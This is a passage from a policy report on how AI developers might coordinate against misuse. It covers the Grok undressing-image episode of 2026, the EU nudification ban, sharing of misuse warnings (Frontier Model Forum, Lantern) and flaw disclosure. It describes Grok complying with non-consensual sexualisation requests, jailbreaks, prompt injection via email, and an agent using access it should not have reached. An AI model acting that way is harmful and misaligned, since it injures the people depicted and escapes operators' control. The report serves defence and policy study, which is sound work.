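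The comparison fits some hazards better than others. Fraud has no threshold of this kind, since every fraud a developer blocks spares a victim whatever other companies do. But developers may well be unsure when a rising number of frauds or psychological injuries calls for a joint response. Mengesha points out that current frameworks have no explicit triggers for agents that commit crimes at scale or for serious psychological harm among vulnerable users, so companies would first discuss such a case while it was happening.

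He proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would run. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan in a standard form. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and duplicated work, and test the plans in exercises. Organisations with good plans might get government contracts or lighter supervision, while those that failed to act on their own triggers could forfeit a bond.

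In one scenario, a popular chatbot might start producing thousands of sexualised images of real people every hour. The developer would say how quickly it would switch the feature off, and app stores and payment companies would say when they would withdraw their services. If every plan relied on someone else acting first, the authority could find this out before any images were produced.

Mengesha acknowledges that companies might file impressive plans they have no ability or intention to carry out, that the scenarios might miss what actually happens, that regulated companies might gain influence over the panel, and that a filed plan could create false confidence. Still, he argues that a few willing participants would benefit from knowing each other's plans even if most of the industry stayed away. The registry would therefore depend less on wide participation than a binding agreement would,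 but the developers most likely to cause trouble are probably also the least likely to file.

### Grok and the sexualised images of early 2026

A real case like that scenario had already begun in late December 2025, when users of the social network X found that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs on request. Grok is made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, examined Grok's public posts over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). The five other leading websites for such content averaged 79 an hour. It is unclear whether that figure is for each site or for all five together, so Grok produced either about 17 or about 85 times as many images as the five sites combined.

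The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced in that time (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative count of 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Researchers usually couldn't tell whether the person in an image had agreed to it, so neither total is a count of victims, though even a small fraction of either would be a large number of people.

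Other large developers' models usually refused such requests. In mid-January, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked it to put them in sexualised or humiliating poses, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. In 17 of those cases, the reporters had told it they would use the image to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or nearly the same requests every time. In later tests by WIRED, described in IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused, but Gemini produced one of the images.

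Their refusals did not protect the people whom Grok undressed, so protection did depend on the least careful developer. But the failure had little to do with the growing number of developers, since it came from a large, well-funded company with a huge audience. Researchers cited by Fortune (2026) said that, unlike rival chatbots, Grok had a built-in way to distribute its images through X. Anyone could reply to a woman's photograph with a short request, and the result appeared publicly beneath it. Many of the people who did so had probably not been refused by another chatbot first. Ease of use can create new misuse as well as attract misuse displaced from other chatbots, and the calculation with 100 fixed units of harm leaves out the new misuse.

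xAI's own precautions seem to have been thin. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. X has to assess the risks of its service every year under EU law, but none of its three reports mentioned Grok. One of them classed the spread of child abuse images as a low risk.

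In mid-January, after worldwide outrage and as several governments were opening investigations, X stopped Grok from making sexualised images in public posts and promised further limits where the law forbids such images. Far fewer of the images then appeared on X, but the chatbot continued to make them in private. When the Reuters reporters repeated their test at the end of January, Grok still complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%). The rate was down from 82%, but the samples are too small to show that xAI had changed anything between the tests. The limits on public posts probably did more good than these results suggest, since they ended the public humiliation that made the episode so harmful.

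Competitors' better conduct apparently put little pressure on xAI. Buyers could have switched to a chatbot that refused such requests, but they were not the people harmed, and some users wanted what competitors would not supply. Governments had more effect, though they were slow. Indonesia and Malaysia acted first, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, while in the United States Grok kept operating that month with little government intervention. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation in January. In October it disclosed new restrictions on Grok and began deciding whether X had broken the law, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports. The European Commission also began an investigation in January, and it was still open in December.

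### The EU ban

On 2 December 2026 the EU began to prohibit AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexual acts, without explicit consent. The ban also covers AI-generated child abuse material. General image tools can stay on the market if they have adequate safeguards against such use (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. An image of a colleague in a bikini, like those Grok made for Reuters, may fall outside the ban because it shows neither intimate parts nor a sexual act.

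The ban makes filters a duty rather than a choice, which should remove part of the problem of private costs, because a company that installs them no longer loses customers to a rival that legally has none. This works only if the ban is applied to the rival too. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most visited undressing sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the first morning of the ban. The ten sites had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. When testers uploaded an AI-generated picture of a person, none of the ten sites rejected it because of its content, and six displayed a nude version for free.

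A few hours is too short a time to judge a law, and the sites may disappear once authorities start to act. But in late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it had not finished enforcing the ones that already applied to X.

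At least two of the sites send photographs to a model that they label as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the label is accurate, Alibaba cannot cut off their access, whereas the developer of a closed model could. The sites also depend on services from large companies such as Cloudflare and Google. There are far fewer of these companies than there are developers or sites, so pressure on them may work where an agreement among developers would not. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) calls on the EU to require app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. It argues that most of this harm occurs on small, often offshore sites, while the strictest EU duties apply only to the largest platforms.

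That seems to conflict with Oh's finding that Grok far outproduced the small sites. Both can be true if Grok caused a short, exceptional surge and the small sites are where the harm persists. In that case, a regulator must deal with both a large company that can do vast damage in a week and many small sites that are hard to find. The Commission has begun with the large intermediaries. It has sent formal requests to Apple, Google and Meta asking how they prevent undressing tools from spreading, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

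### Reasons the argument may be too gloomy

Counting developers exaggerates the problem if most people use only a few products. Fifty companies may be able to build a capable chatbot, but if five of them handle nearly all conversations, a vulnerable teenager talking to a chatbot is almost certainly using one of those five. For harms that users do not seek out, the additive calculation with little displacement is then roughly right, and the number of small developers hardly matters. But misuse may be spread quite differently from ordinary use, because someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has a reason to visit a little-known site.

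Concentration also makes a failure at a big company much worse. If Grok had been one of a thousand obscure image generators, the same missing filter would have harmed far fewer people.

A further objection is that developers copy each other's safeguards, so their failures are not independent. Suppose that 15 of the 20 developers in the earlier example adopt the same protections from a common source. Those 15 then succeed or fail together and count as one, so the chance that all 20 have adequate safeguards is 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, rather than 0.36. The similar refusals by ChatGPT, Llama and Claude are consistent with copying, though similar laws and the embarrassment of failing could also explain them. The improved refusals of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 may be another sign that good practice spreads.

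Copying safeguards makes developers more likely to fail together. With five independent developers, the chance that all five fail at once is about 3 in 10 million. If all five use the same filter, the chance is 5%, and an attacker who finds the right wording can use it against all of them. For hazards that need only one weak developer, this drawback is small compared with the benefit of copying, because one failure was already enough. For harms that add up, a shared flaw could expose nearly every user on the same day, so developers that share a safeguard also need a quick way to tell each other when it breaks.

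The most important reply to the argument is that a small core of developers may be enough. Olson himself noted that groups with one very large member often get what they need, because that member gains enough to pay for everyone. In the $10 million safeguard example, a developer that received 60% of the industry's gain would earn $24 million and would pay for the safeguard even with 49 free riders. Large AI companies also have other reasons to act, since they are the ones legislators summon and prosecutors sue. A core of five also needs far fewer agreements than a group of fifty.

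Whether the careful firms are enough on their own depends on how much of the misuse they block moves to other developers. If none of it moves, the careful firms cut harm by 72%, and persuading all the others to block half of the misuse that reaches them would raise this only to 77%. If half of it moves, the careful firms cut harm by 36%, and the same improvement among the others would raise this to 59%, provided that the people they turned away then gave up. The smaller developers matter much more in the second case, although they still have only 10% of ordinary use.

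Large developers therefore have a reason to help small ones stop professional fraud, because criminals will keep looking for a model that works. They have less reason to wait for small developers before protecting vulnerable users. Helping with fraud need not be expensive. A small company with nobody who studies fraud can still block a prompt that a larger company has identified, if it receives the prompt in time.

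## Sharing warnings about misuse and attacks

A developer that has stopped a fraud can help its rivals stop the same one by sharing details such as the fraudster's prompt and sign-up email addresses. This takes far less work than building a safeguard. But a warning can be wrong or out of date, and it can reach people who would use it for an attack.

### What developers can share

This section covers warnings that companies send each other, not the flaws that outside researchers report to developers. Most of these warnings contain one or more of four kinds of information.

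| Information | Example | What a recipient can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack patterns | The wording of a jailbreak | Test its own model and train it to refuse | Attackers reword the prompt |
| Account and network indicators | Email addresses, internet addresses, links to fake websites | Search its own accounts for the same people | Attackers change their details, and innocent people may share some of them |
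| Digital fingerprints | A code computed from a known abuse image | Block copies of the image | A new image has no fingerprint on file |
| Findings about capabilities | Evidence that a model can build a working cyberattack | Test its own models and prepare defences | The finding may help rivals and attackers |

When another company shares a prompt or image in a warning, the company receiving it can block that material before anyone tries it on its own systems. Shared account indicators help only if the same person also tries to use those systems.

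### One warning from start to finish

Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to write messages that appear to come from a bank. The developer notices that 40 new accounts are using almost the same prompt, and an investigator looks for an innocent explanation. Banks' own security teams write fake messages to train staff, and their prompts could look similar. But these messages link to a newly created website that imitates the bank, so the investigator concludes that the accounts are being used for fraud.

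The investigator then removes personal data that recipients don't need. The conversations contain names and phone numbers of intended victims, and a rival can block the fraud without them. But the rival does need the customer's email addresses to find the same customer on its own service. The developer can turn each address into a hash, a code calculated so that the same address always gives the same result. The rival runs the same calculation on its own customers' addresses and compares the codes. This protection is only partial, since anyone with a long list of email addresses can hash them all and look for matches.

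The developer labels the warning with the type of misuse, the date it last saw each indicator, and how the recipient may use the information. The recipient compares the prompt in the warning with recent requests and checks its accounts for the indicators.

Checking accounts against a warning can produce false matches. Suppose the recipient has 10 million accounts, 500 of which belong to the fraudster's gang, and the warning lists internet addresses the gang has used. The list matches 400 of the gang's accounts. It also matches 0.1% of all other accounts, or about 10,000, because an office or a mobile network can put thousands of people behind one address. Fewer than 4% of the matching accounts therefore belong to the gang. If the recipient also looks for the fraud prompt in each account's history, and this check has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, 320 of the gang's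 accounts and about ten innocent ones remain, which raises the gang's share to 97%.

Delay makes the matches less accurate. If the gang abandons half of its internet addresses every week, after four weeks the original list will match only 25 of its accounts, but still about 10,000 innocent ones. A month of legal review could make the list almost useless, although the prompt might stay useful for longer.

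Finally, the recipient investigates the remaining accounts, closes those that break its rules and trains its model to refuse the prompt. If it instead banned everyone on the first list without investigating, it would close 25 innocent accounts for each fraudulent one. The recipient should also tell the sender what it found, because the sender has no other way to learn that its warnings are poor.

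### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to exchange warnings about their most advanced models. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of warning. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model, such as jailbreaks or training data an attacker has tampered with. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and warnings about them may include details of who is responsible. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon or attacking computer networks.

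Recipients may use shared information only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's brief of May 2026 lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, testing models, planning for incidents and closing a known safety gap with training data. A member that receives a rival's jailbreak can therefore train its own model to refuse it, but can't show it to the rival's customers in a sales pitch.

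The Frontier Model Forum reports that by February 2026 members were exchanging safety protocols as well as jailbreaks and security weaknesses. They had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are requests that a legitimate researcher and an attacker might both make. The Forum calls the first year promising and reports concrete improvements at member firms. But its updates don't include how many warnings were shared, how quickly they arrived or how much misuse they stopped, so outsiders cannot judge how well the channel works.

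In May the Forum was still working on its plan to include other frontier companies. Companies outside the agreement include xAI, whose chatbot produced the sexualised images of early 2026, and the Chinese developers of the leading open-weight models.

All six members had made a broader promise in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which was to work towards sharing information about "trust and safety risks" as well as dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Trust and safety is the industry's name for protecting people from fraud, harassment, child abuse and similar harm online. The companies also promised to establish or join a forum for sharing this information, as SSTI, an American innovation-policy non-profit, noted at the time. The table compares the two texts. Its entries are judgements, because neither text mentions most of the cases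 listed.

| Possible warning | Forum's agreement | 2023 commitment |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that defeats a model's refusals on many subjects | Covered | Covered |
| A model's new ability to break into networks | Covered | Covered |
| Accounts that a fraud gang uses | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Prompts that produce sexualised images of real people | Probably not covered, unless they rely on a general jailbreak | Covered |
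| Signs that a chatbot is worsening users' suicidal thoughts | Not covered | Covered |

The agreement thus covers break-ins by agents fairly well but leaves out most other hazards short of catastrophe. It still gives some protection against those hazards, because a jailbreak that members share out of concern about weapons advice may also get a model to help with fraud, and a member that trains its model against the jailbreak addresses both.

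The Forum chose the narrow scope deliberately, arguing in its brief that a few well-defined risks bring together the specialists working on them, and that companies keep taking part when they receive information they can use. With a vague remit, recipients may get too many reports without context, while important information may reach nobody because no one is responsible for receiving it. The Forum also considers the most serious frontier risks hard to handle through existing channels for AI in general.

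These are good reasons not to send fraud reports to a biosecurity team, but they don't count against a second channel for the same companies' fraud teams, with its own categories and staff. Members could also measure its results sooner, because fraud happens every day.

### Cooperation against distillation

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were also using the Forum to protect their products. They had begun sharing information to detect distillation that breaks their terms of service, according to people familiar with the matter.

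A company that distils a model can spread its requests over many accounts and suppliers. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, described this practice in a joint advisory in September 2026. They accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies bought access through resellers and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked them.

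Sharing helps because each provider sees only part of such a campaign. Suppose three providers each investigate any group of accounts that sends more than 10,000 requests a day. None of them would investigate a campaign that sends 9,000 a day to each, although it sends 27,000 in total. The agencies recommend that developers, cloud companies and services that resell access to several models compare what they see.

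One argument for this cooperation is safety. Meserole (2026) told Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that distillation transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards, and that criminals of all kinds can misuse the copy once its maker releases it openly. CAISI found weaker safeguards in some Chinese open-weight models, which lends this argument some support.

Shared commercial interest probably explains the cooperation better. Distillation harms the developers themselves, because the copy competes with a product they paid to develop, so a rival's warning helps each of them protect its own sales. Fraud mostly harms outsiders, and the Forum's agreement does little to help them. In their summary, the agencies also stress the Chinese companies' lower costs and the threat to American technological leadership, rather than harm to the public. But commercial interest can't fully explain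 the Forum's work, since members were also exchanging jailbreaks, which does much less for their sales.

The cooperation could still reduce misuse. Resellers who hide a distillation campaign can also hide criminals, so developers that compare account details to detect distillation may also cut off some attackers.

The agencies also recommend that developers subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, which would make false matches harder to discover. An innocent customer whose details matched a shared list would get worse answers without knowing why, and so wouldn't know there was anything to appeal, as they would if they lost their account.

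### Lantern and the record in child protection

Child protection offers a longer and better-documented test of sharing between competitors. The Tech Coalition, an industry body, launched Lantern in 2023 so that companies could exchange signals about the sexual exploitation of children. By the end of 2025, 28 technology companies and three financial institutions had enrolled, according to the coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*.

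A Lantern signal can be a web address, a digital fingerprint, a keyword or account details. Someone at the sending company reviews it by hand and attaches at least one standard label before uploading it to a database that Meta hosts. The recipient must investigate for itself and may act only if it finds a breach of its own rules, so a signal never triggers an automatic ban. When the suspected offender is a child, the sender takes extra care to verify the case and shares the signal only with the company directly concerned.

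In one case, police asked Meta for help investigating a man who was producing and distributing abuse material. Meta found what appeared to be a network of people with direct access to children and shared signals about it with other companies. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used the signals to find 18 accounts connected with suspected sales or purchases of abuse material, then closed the accounts and reported them to the authorities. Without Meta's context, Block would have had trouble telling these payments from ordinary ones. Microsoft acted against several Xbox accounts. Police later confirmed that Meta's information had contributed to multiple arrests.

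Participants shared 983,602 signals in 2025 and reported acting against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content as a result. These actions were in addition to any the senders had already taken. They amount to about eight for every 100 signals, but this isn't a success rate, because one signal can expose many accounts and companies don't have to report results, so the true number of actions may be higher. The figures also don't show how many offenders opened new accounts.

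Only 6,941 of the signals (0.7%) contained account information, such as the Discord usernames that Meta shared in another case. The number of such signals has been falling. The Tech Coalition wants companies to send several signals about each offender, which gives recipients more chances to find a match. It also wants them to favour recent events, because recipients may already have found and dealt with older ones.

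Companies withdrew 44,210 signals in 2025 to comply with Lantern's rules on what data they may share and how long they may keep it. The Tech Coalition keeps only the date and type of each withdrawn signal. This protects the people concerned, but nobody can tell from these figures how many signals were mistakes.

### Why generated images escape fingerprint matching

More than a third of Lantern's signals in 2025 were hashes, which can stand in for images as well as email addresses. A service calculates the hash of each uploaded image and compares it with a list of hashes of known abuse images. Companies can therefore share the list without sending each other the images.

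With an exact hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different code, so an offender can evade detection by resizing the picture. Other hashes record the broad pattern of an image, so a slightly altered copy gets a similar code. The service has to decide how much difference to allow. A looser limit catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures. If a service checked a billion innocent images a day and one in ten million matched by chance, its staff would have to clear 100 false matches daily.

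Both kinds of hash recognise only images that somebody has already found, reviewed and listed. An AI image generator can produce a new picture each time, even from the same prompt, and a new picture won't match anything on the list. A looser limit doesn't solve this, because the picture is not an altered copy of a listed one. Once someone reports a generated image, services can use its fingerprint to block further copies, which matters a great deal to a girl whose classmates are sharing it.

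Lantern's figures show companies turning to signals other than hashes. They shared 5,641 signals about AI-generated or AI-altered abuse material and related content in 2025, up from 327 in 2024. All 5,641 were web addresses, most commonly links to undressing services. One such link can lead to thousands of images, so blocking it may achieve more than listing the images one by one, at least until the service moves to a new address.

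Social media companies supplied all 5,641 signals. Companies that run AI image generators could add more useful information, because they can see users' prompts and accounts. For 2026, the Tech Coalition planned to recruit more companies that offer AI products and to start a working group for them.

Companies are also relying more on classifiers, which analyze what an image shows and can therefore flag one that no one has reviewed before. Among the Tech Coalition's members, 41 used image classifiers in 2025, up from 13 in 2022, and the number using video classifiers rose from 4 to 32. A classifier's result is less certain than a match with a reviewed image, so human reviewers have more to check.

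### How security experts rank sharing

Information and incident sharing ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness in an agenda for AI security by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*. The team began with five interviews and then held a workshop where 14 experts rated possible projects from 1 to 5 for importance. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and researchers counted existing efforts with the same aim. The team converted the importance ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a rating of 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. It then calculated:

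cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The two high rankings belong to different proposals, which the team later merged. A proposal for governments to pass intelligence about threats to AI companies ranked second for importance, with a score of 46.75. A proposal to draft protocols for sharing security incidents ranked sixth for cost-effectiveness, with 0.59. A permanent body for sharing information across industry and government, which is closer to what the Forum and Lantern do, ranked seventh for importance, with 37.89, and scored only 0.08 for cost-effectiveness.

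Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives the formula's denominator, about 55 for the protocols and about 470 for the permanent body. The experts must have expected the body to take much more effort, or the researchers found many more existing initiatives, or both. The body's low score is therefore partly a reason to improve existing channels before creating another, as Meserole also advises.

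Small differences in these rankings mean little. At most 14 experts rated each project, so one expert changing a 4 to a 5 would raise that project's average by at least 6.4 points, and fewer than nine points separate second place from seventh. The agenda also focuses on security, including the theft of models by foreign states, so it offers little guidance on fraud or image abuse.

### The August 2026 letter on cyber defence

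In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, called for a global effort against AI-enabled cyberattacks (Crellin, 2026, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*). The number of signatories later passed 150, according to CADE's *Major technology companies call for global push to strengthen cyber defence*.

OpenAI's letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks every organisation to make security an urgent priority for its leaders and to fix its most dangerous weaknesses first. It asks security firms and governments to share intelligence about threats, and governments to pay for defences at essential services that lack the money or staff. It asks AI companies to give defenders models, funding and training, to make agents traceable, and to share tools and threat assessments with governments, security partners and the maintainers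 of open-source software.

This would direct help to hospitals and water companies, which need it most. But the letter contains no deadlines, sums of money or request that AI companies warn each other about the accounts attackers use. It proposes useful measures of progress for security firms, such as how many organisations they protect and how quickly they contain attacks. The Forum could publish similar figures for its own channel.

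### Who should receive warnings

BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, found that offenders may move to smaller platforms, which may be less able to police their services. This is the argument for wide membership. Shared signals can help smaller companies decide what to examine first, but the companies need trained staff because each signal requires investigation. In 2025, only five of Lantern's 31 participants used its automated connection, while 22 worked through a user interface and four had not yet set up access. Staff who look up signals by hand can check only a small fraction of the nearly one million signals a year.

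Fifteen of the 31 companies contributed signals in 2025. A warning keeps its value when another company uses it, so the companies that contributed none aren't necessarily free riders. A small company that sends nothing but blocks the offenders it hears about is doing what the larger ones need. The larger companies may still resent doing most of the work, so it seems fair to ask every member to at least report results.

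Leaks are a stronger argument against wide membership. Microsoft gives about 100 security firms details of flaws in its products up to five days before the public, so they can prepare protections, according to Red Hot Cyber (2025). It expelled a Chinese firm for a leak in 2012, and in 2025 it investigated whether another leak had helped hackers exploit a flaw in SharePoint, its document-sharing software. Member firms received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and attackers were trying to exploit the flaw by 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. The dates are consistent with a leak but don't prove one, because a researcher had demonstrated the flaw at a conference in May and attackers could have learned of it in other ways.

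Microsoft kept its programme for giving firms early notice of cybersecurity flaws, but curbed access for firms in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to the government (Claims Journal, *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws*, 2025). A similar rule for AI warnings would exclude the developers of the leading open-weight models, so misuse that members blocked could continue on those models.

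The risk of a leak grows quickly with membership. If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with six members, 27% with 31 and 63% with 100. The damage depends on what leaks. If a list of fake bank websites leaks, the fraudsters mainly learn that someone has noticed them, whereas leaking a working method of attack could help people who had never heard of it.

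Privacy also suffers more in a large network, because one company's mistake can spread to many others. If a chatbot company wrongly reported someone for fraud and the recipients trusted the report without checking it, that person could also lose an email account and a payment app. Lantern reduces this danger by requiring each company to investigate for itself, though a busy reviewer may still accept a well-known sender's report too readily.

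Legal uncertainty can discourage companies from sharing warnings at all. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring security cooperation. Companies also need to trust that recipients will not use a warning to embarrass them or win their customers.

Membership should therefore vary with the information, as Gekker and colleagues suggest in proposing different levels of access. Developers can send fraud prompts and the addresses of undressing services to almost any company able to block them. A leaked prompt might help a few more criminals, but the largest services would usually have blocked it by then. Details of people's accounts should go only to companies with trained reviewers and an appeals process. Evidence of a new ability to break into networks should stay with a few developers and defenders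 until they have had time to prepare. The Forum's six members are a reasonable starting group for warnings about new capabilities, but far too few for warnings about fraud.

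## Reporting flaws, incidents and near misses

Developers can warn each other only about problems they know of, and people outside the companies find many that developers miss. Outsiders usually find flaws, which are conditions or behaviours that allow violations of an AI system's safety or security policy, whether or not harm has resulted. The finder has to get the details to everyone who can fix the flaw before they reach someone who would exploit it. Evidence of an incident or near miss is usually held by the company involved, which may be reluctant to share it.

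### Why one flaw affects many models

Similar AI systems often share the same flaws, according to Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025). One likely reason is that developers train models by similar methods on much of the same text, so a prompt that gets past one model's refusals may also work on a competitor's model. Flaws also pass down the supply chain. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model starts with that model's flaws, and products built on a closed model can share its flaws too.

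A researcher who reports a jailbreak to one developer protects only the users of one model, unless that developer tells the others. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange jailbreaks, but *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

### Coordinated disclosure in software

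Software companies and security researchers have worked out a procedure over three decades called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw first reports it privately to the software's maker. The maker confirms the flaw and prepares a fix, while the researcher keeps quiet until an agreed date. The maker then releases the fix, and one or both of them publish the details so that users know to install it and other makers can check their own products.

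Notifying the maker privately keeps the flaw from criminals while nobody has a defence against it. Without an agreed date for publication, the maker could keep the flaw secret forever and would have little reason to hurry. Research cited by Longpre and colleagues found that disclosure greatly sped up the release of fixes.

The procedure gets harder when several companies' products share a flaw. Suppose three companies need 20, 45 and 80 days to fix it. If the first publishes the details when its own fix is ready, criminals have 25 days to attack the second company's customers and 60 days to attack the third's. A coordinator can tell all three and ask them to wait until day 80, or choose an earlier date if attackers have already found the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has long done this work for software.

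Public catalogues score known flaws by severity and give them identifiers, so everyone can tell which flaw a warning concerns. Many companies pay researchers who report flaws through bug bounty programmes. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to have a disclosure process, and US civilian agencies must have a disclosure policy.

### What carries over to AI

Private notice, an agreed date and a coordinator all make sense for AI. Fixes to a closed model can reach users faster than ordinary software fixes, because the developer changes the model or its filters on its own servers and users don't have to install anything.

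It is harder to say when an AI flaw is fixed, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time and a jailbreak may work only sometimes. Suppose a jailbreak works in 3% of attempts and the developer's repair cuts this to 1%. If attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times still has a 63% chance of at least one success, down from 95%. Even at 0.1%, the chance would be about 10%. A fraudster who needs only one good message to copy might be willing to make 100 attempts. The researcher and developer would therefore need to agree on an acceptable success rate, and the developer would also need to notice accounts that keep trying.

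Outsiders have trouble checking the repair because a hosted model can change without a visible version number. Some failures have no discrete repair. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that when an agent finds and uses access it shouldn't have reached, there is no patch to issue and no identifier to publish (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). The company can restrict the agent's permissions, but the tendency that led it to use the access may remain.

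The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but it cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone who wants the flaw can keep an old copy, so there is no date after which publishing the details becomes harmless.

How much this matters depends on who runs the model. Someone who downloads a model to write fraudulent messages can remove its refusals by fine-tuning, so keeping a jailbreak secret from them achieves little. But a hospital that runs the same model will want a fix, and can install it, if an attacker can take over its agent through instructions hidden in an email. In that case the researcher should give the developer, the main hosts and large users time to act before publishing a working attack. Hosts can replace the version they offer and product makers can add filters, although some users will miss the notice.

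### Twelve reporting systems

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 prominent systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Four belong to developers (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google) and accept reports only about the developer's own products. The other eight cover any company's AI and belong to security organisations, incident databases and similar bodies. One of these, the OECD's reporting framework, is not yet open to the public, though some countries use it internally.

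The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Most fields are optional, so the number of required fields better measures the minimum work. The table shows seven of the 12 systems, along with FLARE-AI, the new system the team built.

| System | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security form | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
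| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | No |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. Anonymity protects a researcher who fears retaliation, for instance because the test broke a product's terms of use, but it also prevents the developer from asking how to reproduce the flaw. Nine offer a route to publication. Eight have some process for sharing reports with others, such as affected companies or governments, though they may rarely use it.

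The forms also lack questions that would speed up a repair. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes and runs inside other companies' products. A developer needs to know which of these the researcher used, but most forms have space only for the model's name. Only Google's and CERT's forms include a question about whether the researcher has published the flaw or is about to, which would help the developer judge how urgent the repair is.

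Researchers can struggle to find the right form for reporting a flaw. Many of those interviewed didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and some people post jailbreaks on social media instead. Google divides prompt attacks into four categories, accepts three in its security programme and sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere. A researcher who finds a prompt that produces sexualised images could easily conclude that nobody wants the report.

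Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers and 14 academic researchers. People who report flaws wanted short forms, while those who receive the reports wanted enough detail to act on them. FLARE-AI is meant to meet both needs, with six required fields and optional questions that appear only when an earlier answer makes them relevant.

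### One submission to several recipients

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets three companies' chatbots to write messages impersonating a real bank. On the FLARE-AI form, she first indicates whether the flaw has already caused harm (no), whether someone with bad intent could use it (yes), and whether it involves child sexual abuse material (no). Based on these answers, the form shows her the questions for a vulnerability.

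If she had answered yes to the third question, the form would have stopped and directed her to the proper authorities. Possessing such material can be a crime even for someone who only wants to report it, and of the 12 existing systems, only the AI Incident Database had guidance on this.

The researcher then selects the three chatbots and describes the flaw. She can add the exact versions, the steps to reproduce the flaw, any evidence and her plans for publication. She rates its severity separately for an individual and for society, because a flaw that does little harm to each person can do a great deal of harm across millions of users.

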